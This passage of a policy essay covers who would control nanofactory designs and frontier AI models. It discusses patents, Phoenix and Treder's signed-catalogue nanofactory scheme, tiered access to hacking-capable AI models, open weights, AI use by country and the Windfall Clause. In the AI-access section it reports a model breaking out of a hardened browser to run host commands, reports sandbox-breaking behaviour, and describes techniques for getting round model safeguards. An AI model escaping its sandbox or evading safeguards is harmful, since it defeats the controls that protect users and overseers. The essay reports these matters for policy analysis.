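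This part of their argument assumes a very stable world. Wars, confiscation and bad laws have destroyed many fortunes, and a technology powerful enough to end human labour might well bring more upheaval. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several of the essay's unstated assumptions, including that humanity survives, that people still own most of the capital and that everyone keeps respecting property rights at any scale. He agrees that inequality grows without limit if all of these hold, and calls it "basic math", but he doesn't think they would hold. AI systems would probably be the best investors, so if the law let them own property, they would end up with nearly all of it. If the law didn't, he sees little reason for a superintelligence to respect human property claims.

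Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment the previous section described, makes the same complaint in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. He mocks people who have stopped believing that their labour will always be valuable and now believe that their AI shares will be. This is a reasonable criticism of the forecast, but it doesn't support the hope that markets will share the gains. In these scenarios, the rich lose their fortunes because somebody stronger takes them, and nobody has explained why the new owner would be more generous.

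### Who owns the design of a wheelchair

If nanotechnology led to a machine that could make almost anything from cheap feedstock, most of a product's value would lie in its design file, so it would matter who owned that file. The law professor Mark Lemley describes a more modest version of this change in *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2014). The paper observes that the internet separated information from the physical objects that used to carry it, and that 3D printing, robotics and synthetic biology could similarly separate the design of goods from their manufacture. *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society* (Beebe, 2019) quotes Lemley as expecting that people could make most things they want for "essentially the cost of raw materials".

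Prices could still be high, because patents, copyrights and other intellectual property rights let an owner stop people from copying something that would otherwise be free or cheap to copy. Lemley writes that these rights "artificially replicate scarcity". The usual justification is that nobody would spend years on an invention if anyone could copy it the next day.

Suppose a company holds the patent on a folding wheelchair that weighs 10 kilograms. A million people want one, and the most each would pay varies evenly from nothing to $1,000. The company has to charge everyone the same price. If an ordinary factory makes the chair for $400, the most profitable price is $700, and 300,000 people buy it. A nanofactory then cuts the cost to $10:

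| | Price | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory, patented design | $700 | 300,000 |
| Nanofactory, patented design | $505 | 495,000 |
| Nanofactory, free design | $10 | 990,000 |

The new technology helps buyers even with the patent in place, but only half of the saving reaches them. The company makes about $245 million, and 495,000 people who would have paid the cost of production go without. Many of them would be poor, since what people are willing to pay depends on their wealth.

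A patent on a wheelchair gives its owner much less power if a rival can design a different one that is just as good. Patents also expire, as CBN's will. Copyright lasts far longer, often for seventy years after the author's death, though it generally doesn't protect an object's useful function. A patent on the nanofactory itself would matter more than a patent on any single product, because its owner could charge for everything the machine made. Secret designs might matter even more, since they don't expire.

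### Could patents keep abundance away?

Lemley thinks that efforts to keep designs scarce may fail. Copyright owners responded to the internet by filing about 50,000 lawsuits, winning tougher laws and paying for public education campaigns, but they couldn't stop people from copying music and films. He also questions whether society needs such strong rights, because people kept creating despite the copying, and wrote encyclopaedia articles, recipes and software without pay. He believes that companies often innovate more because of competition than because they hope for a monopoly. He compares intellectual property to the old rules that kept new competitors out of the airline, trucking and telephone industries. Many of those industries worked better after governments removed the rules.

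The music industry's recovery supports him. Desai and Lemley report that its revenue bottomed out in 2014 and then grew for seven years, to $25.9 billion in 2021, as companies sold cheap access to almost everything through streaming. Similarly, film studios first priced videotapes at $80 to $90, so mostly rental shops bought them, but some studios found they could sell tapes directly to the public at $19.95. By 1996, Americans were spending $7.2 billion a year buying tapes and another $9.2 billion renting them.

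But songs are an easy case, because someone can write one in an afternoon and a bad one doesn't hurt anybody. A new drug or aircraft engine needs years of expensive testing, even if the finished design costs nothing to copy. Volunteers could produce excellent chairs and toys, while companies might still want patents before they paid for clinical trials. AI could reduce the cost of designing and testing such things, which would weaken the case for patents, but it would also let the company with the best AI produce and patent designs faster than anyone else.

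Cheap designs don't guarantee a successful business either. Desai and Lemley give the example of Local Motors, an American company that held a public competition to design a car, paid the winner $7,500 and built a prototype in just over two months. The car had 49 parts, most of them 3D-printed. The company planned to sell it for $18,000 to $30,000, but closed in January 2022. Beebe suspects that legal scholars, including himself, have been too excited about 3D printing and that widespread home production is still a long way off.

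Established companies would also resist. Lemley predicts, in Beebe's summary, that they would demand stronger laws against people who copy protected designs and against the makers of the machines. Mehra (2016), in *Competition Law for a Post-Scarcity World*, gives a reason to expect more such resistance as production costs approach zero. A company that can hardly make its product any cheaper has little to gain from efficiency, so it may get a better return from lobbying, colluding with competitors or shutting them out. He concludes that governments should enforce competition law more actively when costs are this low.

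Owners can also profit from abundance by controlling access to it, as in telecommunications. *The illusion of abundant communications and the ghost of Red Lion* describes how websites and apps multiplied while the networks that connect people to them remained a bottleneck. Free designs could face the same problem if one company controlled the machines or the feedstock.

Some scarcity would probably survive because people want it. Beebe argues that even in a very rich society, people would look for rare things that set them apart, and that intellectual property law would keep those things rare. An authentic designer handbag might cost thousands of dollars while an identical copy cost $3 to print. This seems fairly harmless for handbags, but it would be much worse if the law also kept insulin or water filters scarce.

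Whether markets spread the benefits might depend more on how nanofactories are built than on the law. Music companies struggled to stop copying because an ordinary computer will copy any file. A nanofactory that made only products on an approved list, as Drexler proposed for safety, could just as easily block designs the user hadn't paid for. Whoever kept the list could then protect design owners far more effectively than 50,000 lawsuits protected music companies.

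## Could every household safely have a nanofactory?

An approved list could also stop people from making weapons. A nanofactory that can make almost anything can make them, including kinds that nobody has designed yet. But if a government keeps nanofactories from the public for that reason, people also go without the cheap goods that made them want the machines.

Bostrom described the general form of this problem in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Luckily, nuclear weapons need rare materials and large industrial sites. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesised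 that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain, unless police can stop nearly every dangerous individual and states can reliably restrain one another.

A nanofactory in every home could be a black ball. If each of *N* households has a probability *p* of using its machine for mass murder in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 million households has a one in 100 million chance, *p*, of misusing its nanofactory in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63% a year. If *p* were a tenth as large, the chance would reach 63% over ten years. Checking buyers' backgrounds could lower *p*, but never to zero, so the machine itself has to block dangerous uses.

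### A machine that asks permission

The fullest plan for a nanofactory that every household could safely have is in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003). Phoenix and Treder ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a New York group that studied the technology's dangers. Their paper was partly a reply to the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who had treated regulation as a single scale from a total ban to complete freedom. They agreed with him that too much restriction would drive the work underground, but thought he had merged the decision about the machine with the decision about its products. A car made by a nanofactory, for example, can't copy itself any more than a steel car can. They argued that everyone could have a nanofactory if it built only safe things.

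In one nanofactory design, the fabricators are fastened inside a box and depend on its power supply. A fabricator stolen from the box couldn't work, which addresses the fear of runaway swarms.

The box must also get permission from a central controller every time it makes something. It accepts only files with a valid cryptographic signature, a code that only the controller can produce. Phoenix and Treder considered storing a fixed set of designs in each machine instead, but then the owner could never add a new one, and a thief could take the machine apart and reprogram it. A connected machine would report any tampering as it happened, and the police would arrest whoever was responsible. If somebody cut the connection, the machine could permanently disable itself. The controller could also shut down every machine of a model that turned out to have a security flaw.

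The design software is meant to stop users from inventing their own nanofactory. It works in blocks a thousand atoms wide, about the size of the blocks in Phoenix's earlier design. A block can contain a motor or a computer, but it is much too big to position single molecules. No arrangement of blocks can perform mechanosynthesis unless at least one block contains the machinery for it.

Finally, Phoenix and Treder would let people copy the approved machine without limit, and each copy would have the same restrictions as the original. Corvane's owners needed the ministry to keep the nanofactory off its list, but in their proposal it is on the list from the beginning. This is both generous and a safety measure, because people who can easily get a good legal machine have less reason to look for an illegal one.

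### A trolley that climbs stairs

Suppose a retired bus driver wants a shopping trolley that can climb the stairs to her flat. She opens the design program and puts together wheels, motors, a battery and a frame from blocks that other people have designed. She doesn't need to know any chemistry. The program calculates how much energy the trolley stores and how much computing power it contains, and checks that the frame will hold. Her nanofactory will build the unfinished design only for her. The first trolley tips over on the landing, so she widens the base and makes another that evening.

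When it works, she submits it for general release. A simple toy might need only the automatic check, but a motorised trolley carrying 20 kilograms above other people's heads goes to human assessors, much as a new appliance would today. She decides whether to charge for it. Individual countries can forbid its manufacture, and a tag in the file lists those that do. The controller then signs the file and adds it to a worldwide catalogue. When her neighbour orders a trolley, his machine confirms that it is connected to the real catalogue, checks the signature, collects any fee and starts building.

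Her next idea is a device to make her husband's heart medicine, and this would be much more tightly restricted. Blocks are too large to take part in the body's chemistry, so the device would have to manipulate molecules, and Phoenix and Treder would carefully control any product that does so, even while someone was designing it. They suggest that some medical tools might be available only at a doctor's request. People could therefore make pumps, solar panels and syringes with few restrictions, which would greatly help poor countries, but new drugs would still go through something like the present system.

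The automatic check also has a gap, because it examines one design at a time, while Phoenix and Treder would let people make approved products in any quantity. A small delivery drone is harmless enough to approve, but ten thousand of them might be dangerous if their owner added something to each one afterwards.

### Soldiers, shopkeepers and programmers

Somebody has to run the catalogue. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) proposes a new international administration, like those others have proposed for atomic energy and AI, on the grounds that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks.

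Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, argued that nanotechnology involves three kinds of work whose rules contradict one another, and he didn't want the staff administering it to share a single outlook. He took the rules for security and commerce from Jane Jacobs, best known for her books on cities, and added a third set for things that people can copy freely, such as software.

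| | Security | Commerce | Free sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Rely on it | Shun it | Shun it |
| Trade | Shun it | Rely on it | Shun it |
| Information | Deceive if the task requires it | Be honest | Publish everything |
| Property | Defend your territory | Respect contracts | Credit authors, ignore ownership |

Phoenix wanted separate organisations with clear boundaries, because soldiers and shopkeepers need different habits and either would fail by adopting the other's. Security bodies would ban dangerous products and hunt for illegal machines, with broad powers to use force. They would not be allowed to trade, a rule meant to make them harder to bribe. Companies would pay for much of the development and sell designs, but would have no obligation to people who can't afford their products. Volunteers would fill that gap by giving designs away, as programmers did with the free operating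 system Linux.

This answers the problem of the $505 wheelchair fairly well, since a volunteer could publish a rival design for free. Phoenix wanted such designs to carry no royalties or taxes if possible, because every extra charge would send more people to the black market.

He was less sure that the volunteers would cooperate. Free-sharing communities dislike authority, and he thought getting them to accept regulation might be the hardest part. He hoped designers would need long training, during which they could learn to be responsible. A year later, he and Treder were promising software so simple that children could invent robots with it. Such simple software is better for innovation, but it removes most of the training he had hoped would teach designers responsibility.

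### What one broken machine would do

Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", using methods already found in smart cards and mobile phones. The history of copy protection is discouraging. In 1999, hackers published a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs, and after that anyone could do it without special skill. A nanofactory that alerts the police would be harder to break into than a DVD player, but attackers would also have far more to gain, and they might include governments with excellent laboratories.

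Phoenix and Treder acknowledge that even one person who got round the restrictions could build an unrestricted nanofactory and hand out copies. The controller couldn't switch those copies off, because the builder could leave out the part that responds to its commands. Shutting down the flawed model would stop other people from doing the same, but it would also disable every honest household's machine.

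How bad this gets depends on how long each machine takes to copy itself. At one copy a day, police who take a week to find the culprit face 128 machines, which they might be able to round up. Phoenix and Treder cite Drexler's much faster estimate of one hour. At that rate, there could be nearly 17 million machines after a day. Phoenix guessed that a tabletop model might weigh two pounds, so those machines would contain about 15,000 tonnes of material, and somebody would probably notice an order that large. Controlling feedstock might therefore be a better second line of defence than any safeguard built into the machine. It wouldn't help much against someone who needed only a few machines to make one very dangerous product.

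Drexler had considered these dangers in *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle credit with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular machines that copy themselves. One safeguard he described was a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb. A researcher would control the assemblers inside from a computer and could build anything, even a replicator, but only information could leave. The laboratory would destroy its contents if someone tried to break in or something inside started to escape. Researchers could therefore build designs that CRN's software would block. But households would get no goods from such a laboratory, and a dangerous design could still leave as information and reach somebody with an unsealed machine.

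His other idea, the active shield, assumes that containment will eventually fail. Defensive machines would spread through the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The difficulty is finding the replicators. Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* compares this with monitoring nuclear weapons, which is relatively unintrusive because ordinary people don't need uranium or anything resembling a nuclear test. Molecular weapons could come from small laboratories whose equipment also has innocent uses, so monitoring them would require "almost unimaginable surveillance levels".

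The novelist John Robert Marlow, writing for Nanotechnology Now (2004), called active shields "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that his own alternative plan was also insane in its way. Shields might still be worth having, if only because CRN's scheme offers so little protection after a break-in. But they would have to defeat attacks, and Phoenix came to think that attacking with nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier than defending against them.

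### The second inventor

CRN's controls apply only to machines descended from the first nanofactory. If another group developed its own, the central controller would have no control over it. Phoenix and Treder wrote that a second project would be "far easier and far more dangerous" than the first. They proposed making the first machine so widely available that few people would bother to develop another.

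That should work on customers. It is much less likely to work on a general who wants weapons the catalogue forbids, or on a government that doesn't trust whoever keeps the catalogue. Foresight Institute's *administering nanotechnology*, an early sketch of the scheme, predicts that any organisation left out of the administration will try to sabotage it. The administration would therefore need to include nearly every capable state, or be able to stop those that stayed outside. If it relied on stopping them, it would start to look like a party to the arms race that CRN wanted to prevent.

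By 2014, Phoenix had changed his mind about how the technology should be developed. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) records his view that open work by hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. He expected open work to lack the military component and to move gradually, giving society time to adjust. One country would also be less likely to get far enough ahead to frighten others into attacking.

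Phoenix's model was RepRap, a project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could make its own plastic parts. Phoenix suggested paying a few scientists and their students to design cheap kits for hobby groups. He thought a well-planned effort could build objects a thousandth of a millimetre across within about five years, but would not produce a nanofactory soon.

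This goes well beyond the free sharing Phoenix wanted in 2002, because volunteers would publish the design of the machine itself, not just designs for products to make on a locked one. Nobody would need to fear a second inventor, since there would be no monopoly to break. But nobody would control the technology either, and nobody can recall a published design, as with open-weight AI models. If attack is easier than defence, the openness that reassures governments would also equip murderers. Phoenix seems to have seen this problem, since he wanted a group of experts to judge first whether the technology was too dangerous for hobbyists.

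### Who could overrule the administrator?

CRN's administrator would decide what anyone may make, and would know what everyone had made and where. It would presumably need some unrestricted machines for its own engineers. It could also switch off a country's nanofactories in an afternoon, which would be like a blockade if ordinary factories had closed because nobody needed them.

Phoenix and Treder say little about how to challenge the administration's decisions. They compare product approval to the work of the US Food and Drug Administration, but an American company can take that agency to court, and they name no court for the catalogue. Automatic checks would make the easy cases less arbitrary, but people would still decide the hard cases and the national restrictions, which a government could use to ban radios before an election, as Corvane's ministry did. The administration would also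 not be neutral between newcomers and established powers, since Phoenix and Treder write that further regulation will be needed to "preserve the interests of existing commercial and military institutions".

Treder and Phoenix both saw the danger of concentrated power. Treder's definition of responsible nanotechnology included preventing a monopoly by any one nation, bloc or company. Phoenix warned that an organisation which seized power outside its proper area, and kept it for even a few years, might provoke a violent response. His plan to separate security from commerce would make some kinds of corruption harder. But all three kinds of organisation would depend on the same controller, and he doesn't explain how the other two could resist if the security body took it over.

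The Foresight Institute has a better answer to this, although it developed the idea for active shields. It argues that a single global protector would attract people who want to abuse the position, and that criminals could blackmail even honest officials. It prefers several systems designed not to trust one another, which would monitor each other and have enough combined force to defeat any one that goes rogue.

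The catalogue could work in a similar way, with five bodies in different countries each holding a key and any approval or shutdown needing three of them. If each body has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, and they fail independently, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single administrator. Three honest bodies could also approve a product that the other two wanted to suppress. The protection is weaker if the bodies rely on the same safety software, or on governments in the same alliance, because they could then all fail together.

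CRN said that designing the administration would be extremely difficult and getting governments to adopt it would be even harder, according to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). Treder thought that setting it up might take twenty years. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that a secret government project could build the technology in as few as ten. His forecasts deserve some scepticism, since he had suggested that the technology might arrive by about 2013, according to Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). But if both estimates are roughly right, a government could start a secret project after negotiations began and finish it years before they ended.

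## Who gets to use the most capable AI systems?

Phoenix and Treder's nanofactory would need permission from a central controller before it made anything. The most capable AI models already work similarly. They run in data centres that the developer owns or rents, every request goes through the developer's software, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that they considered too good at hacking to offer everyone in full, so they had to decide who would get the less restricted versions.

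### Five levels of access

By the end of November 2026, what people could do with the best AI depended on which of these groups they belonged to:

| Group | What they could use |
|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | New models, before anyone else |
| Approved organisations and governments | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals |
| Paying customers | Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and Astra with its standard safeguards |
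| Free users | Weaker models |
| Anyone with suitable hardware | Open-weight models |

Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Fable's filters catch hacking tasks and most biology research, and an older, weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biologist who pays for Fable therefore can't use it for most of her research, and she needs Anthropic's approval to use Mythos. Free users get neither Fable nor Opus, the tier below it, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

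### Mythos and its chosen users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to a group called Project Glasswing, whose members were to find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners for whom an attack on their code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet security requirements.

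This criterion is reasonable, but it favours organisations that are already large. In October Anthropic replaced the selected group with a programme that security workers could apply to join, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
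| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher needs a paid account and a government photo ID to apply for the lowest tier. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a recent sample of its work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier.

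Anthropic tested the access tiers with Opus 5.5 on ten simulated hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by an ordinary user at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense access and 34 with Red Team access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. A bank that joined in April therefore keeps the least restricted access, while a competitor that applies now faces a review with no target date.

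A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its guide for applicants doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

The US government can overrule Anthropic. On 12 June it ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and said it had seen the technique find only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI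 to release GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. That complaint is reasonable, and a security firm that Anthropic turns down could make much the same one about Anthropic, although a company refusing to sell something is less coercive than a government forbidding the sale.

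### Astra and the promise of wider access

OpenAI decided in September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in one test Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

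OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely while reserving advanced hacking work for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether OpenAI had chosen well. Anthropic at least published a list of its main partners in April.

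Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security workers, was supposed to widen access. It has a basic tier called Blue and a more selective one called Red. Blue made little difference to advanced work in an earlier test. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, the Blue version 2%, and a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, 95%.

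OpenAI said in September that Blue members would get Astra for advanced work after the testers did. At the end of November, members with only Blue approval still had Astra's standard safeguards, according to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak. To have those safeguards relaxed, users needed to belong to an organisation with Red approval, which individuals can't apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialist model, requires a further, separate approval.

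OpenAI decides who gets access by weighing the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity generally. A contract doesn't guarantee access. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and some regions are excluded. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, customer support can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants can try again, but the page lists no option for outside review.

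### What the head start buys

The argument for restricted release is that defenders who get the model early can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have anything as good. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI seems to have developed a comparable model in three months.

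Defenders have used the time to find flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated serious. These are Anthropic's own figures, from only 33 reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways.

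Repairs are much slower. By October, developers had released just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 1,550 a month. Even if every patch fixed a serious flaw, fixing the remaining 23,700 at that pace would take another 15 months, until early 2028. The pace could improve, since Mythos can also write patches. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so a longer head start in finding them may achieve little unless repairs speed up.

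Restricted release also gives developers, partners and governments an ability that nobody else has. Several partners sell security products, and OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products. A smaller competitor without approval can't offer the same service. OpenAI considers sales to defenders an important source of revenue, which gives it a financial interest in deciding who counts as trustworthy.

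Governments have a sharper conflict of interest, because they can use an unrepaired flaw for spying. The US National Security Agency is widely believed to have kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. In 2017 hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

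No public evidence shows that any government has misused Mythos or Astra in this way. But the US government helps choose Anthropic's most trusted users, is one of OpenAI's testers, and in November gained wider access to Mythos for its own security teams. In Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), an executive at the defence contractor Booz Allen calls finding flaws a "clear U.S. advantage" that the country should maintain. A hospital in Brazil may benefit when an American partner repairs software they both use, but it has no say in what the partner repairs first. Exclusive access is also one of the coup risk factors described earlier.

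A short delay in public access seems justified when a model can attack systems that millions of people rely on. The case weakens as the delay grows. The companies would be easier to trust if they published an end date, named their partners and let an independent party hear appeals.

### Open weights and the argument for defence

Some security researchers think the present limits favour attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their complaint that Blue members must work with restricted tools while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

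One response is to release model weights to everybody. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers, keep patient records private and adapt the model to its own language. Nobody could switch off the hospital's copy the way Anthropic switched off Fable in June. Independent researchers could study the model without the developer's permission, and competing companies could host it cheaply.

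Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argued more broadly for spreading technology in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his position "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without appointing a central authority to decide who is good. One of his examples was Switzerland, whose mountains have helped its people resist larger powers.

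Project Glasswing is defensive, but it isn't decentralised, since a company picks the defenders. Releasing Mythos's weights would decentralise access, but might help attackers more than defenders while tens of thousands of serious flaws remained unfixed. Buterin's aims of defence and decentralisation conflict here, and d/acc has no rule for which takes priority. It is clearer that the software itself should be made so secure that it matters less who has the best hacking model.

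Buterin doesn't oppose all central control. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't use them to favour one company or country.

The main objection to open weights is misuse. A user can train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, the developer can't see what the user does with it, and nobody can recall the file. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, a single release could cause a disaster.

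Defenders of openness reply that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, makes this argument, comparing what a criminal could do with open models to what they could already do with search engines and other tools. Publishing a model's weights may add little danger if an equivalent closed model will explain the same attack. Closed models' safeguards do sometimes fail. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, leaving the rest for other defences to catch, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts.

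This reply works well for models that only match what is already available, but poorly for the first model to do something new. Its strength also depends on the kind of harm. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but nobody can make people immune to a disease that quickly. Open models already lag behind closed ones, which creates an unplanned waiting period. A developer could use that period deliberately by keeping a model closed while partners fix the flaws it finds, then publishing the weights once tests show that it adds little to existing dangers. Tests might never show this for models that could help someone start a pandemic.

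### Where people use AI

Ordinary use is a better guide to who benefits from AI, since most people don't need a hacking model. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months.

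Income doesn't explain all of the difference between countries. The estimate was 64% for the United Arab Emirates and only 28.3% for the United States, where many leading models come from. ChatGPT use was also growing fastest in poorer countries by mid-2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI.

Paid professional tools may be less evenly spread. The *Anthropic Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of people, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Across countries, 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person. If that pattern holds over large differences, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude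 about five times as much per person.

AI use is also uneven within countries. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Education in America is closely related to income.

All these figures predate Mythos and Astra. Most of them probably understate the inequality, because they count a student who asks one free question the same as a company that runs hundreds of AI agents all day.

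Price explains part of the gap. A $20 monthly subscription is 0.4% of income for somebody who earns $5,000 a month, but 13% for somebody who earns $150. Heavy use costs far more. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, so a job that reads 20 million and writes one million costs $200. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, cost $1.2 million. A volunteer who maintains such software could have full approval and still be unable to afford a search like that. OpenAI offers subsidies to some nonprofits and maintainers, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither money nor access.

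Free open-weight models can reach people whom subscriptions don't. Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Somebody still has to pay for the chips that run these models, though, and American export controls affect who can buy them. A rule issued in January 2025 would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The controls on China remained, and they make it harder for Chinese companies to train models and to serve large numbers of users, including those in other countries.

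The directive of June 2026 went further by restricting use of the model itself. In its advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests that AI companies may now have to consider checking their users' nationality. A German engineer could lose access overnight even if she lived in California and worked for an American company. Such controls work only on models that a company hosts, because a government can't withdraw a file people have already downloaded. The controls may therefore push foreign users towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

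### A share of the computing power

In a 2024 interview on the *All-In* podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a more direct way to spread access. Everybody might get a share of the computing power that runs a future model, instead of a universal basic income in cash. They could use it, sell it or give it to someone else, such as a cancer researcher. The idea became known as universal basic compute.

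How the scheme defines a slice matters a great deal. Suppose a government gives every adult 100 million tokens a year, worth $300 at $3 per million. If prices then fall by 99.5%, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, the allowance is worth $1.50. It still buys the same number of answers, but it provides little income. A fixed percentage of all the computing power in use would protect people better, because it would grow as data centres expanded. It would also cost the owners more, and Altman didn't explain who would make them provide it.

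Cash is more flexible than a reserved share of computing power for people who need food or rent. The share has an advantage if chips become so scarce that companies outbid everyone else. But poor people would probably sell their shares to those same companies. If the law let them sell their rights permanently, a few buyers could again end up with most of the computing power.

A right to use a share of the computing time would also not make people owners of the machines. Each person could sell their hours, but the data centre's shareholders would still collect the profits on everything else and decide whether to build another. The developer would still choose which model ran on the chips. It could give everyone their full allowance while making the public model refuse more requests and keeping a better model for its staff. Open weights give users more control because they can change their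 own copy, but users still have no say over the next model or whether its developer publishes it.

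## Can companies bind themselves to share benefits and power?

Nothing in Altman's scheme for sharing computing power would make the owners take part. They could bind themselves, which is easiest before they have much to give away. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues described one way to do this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI company that signed the clause would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large compared with the world economy.

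### A promise about enormous profits

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the idea with a schedule that works like income tax bands:

| Annual profit, as a share of world output | Part of the profit in that band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, roughly today's figure, and a company that has signed makes a $3 trillion profit. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion, or $360 billion. The total is about $371 billion, which is 12% of the profit and about $45 for every person in the world.

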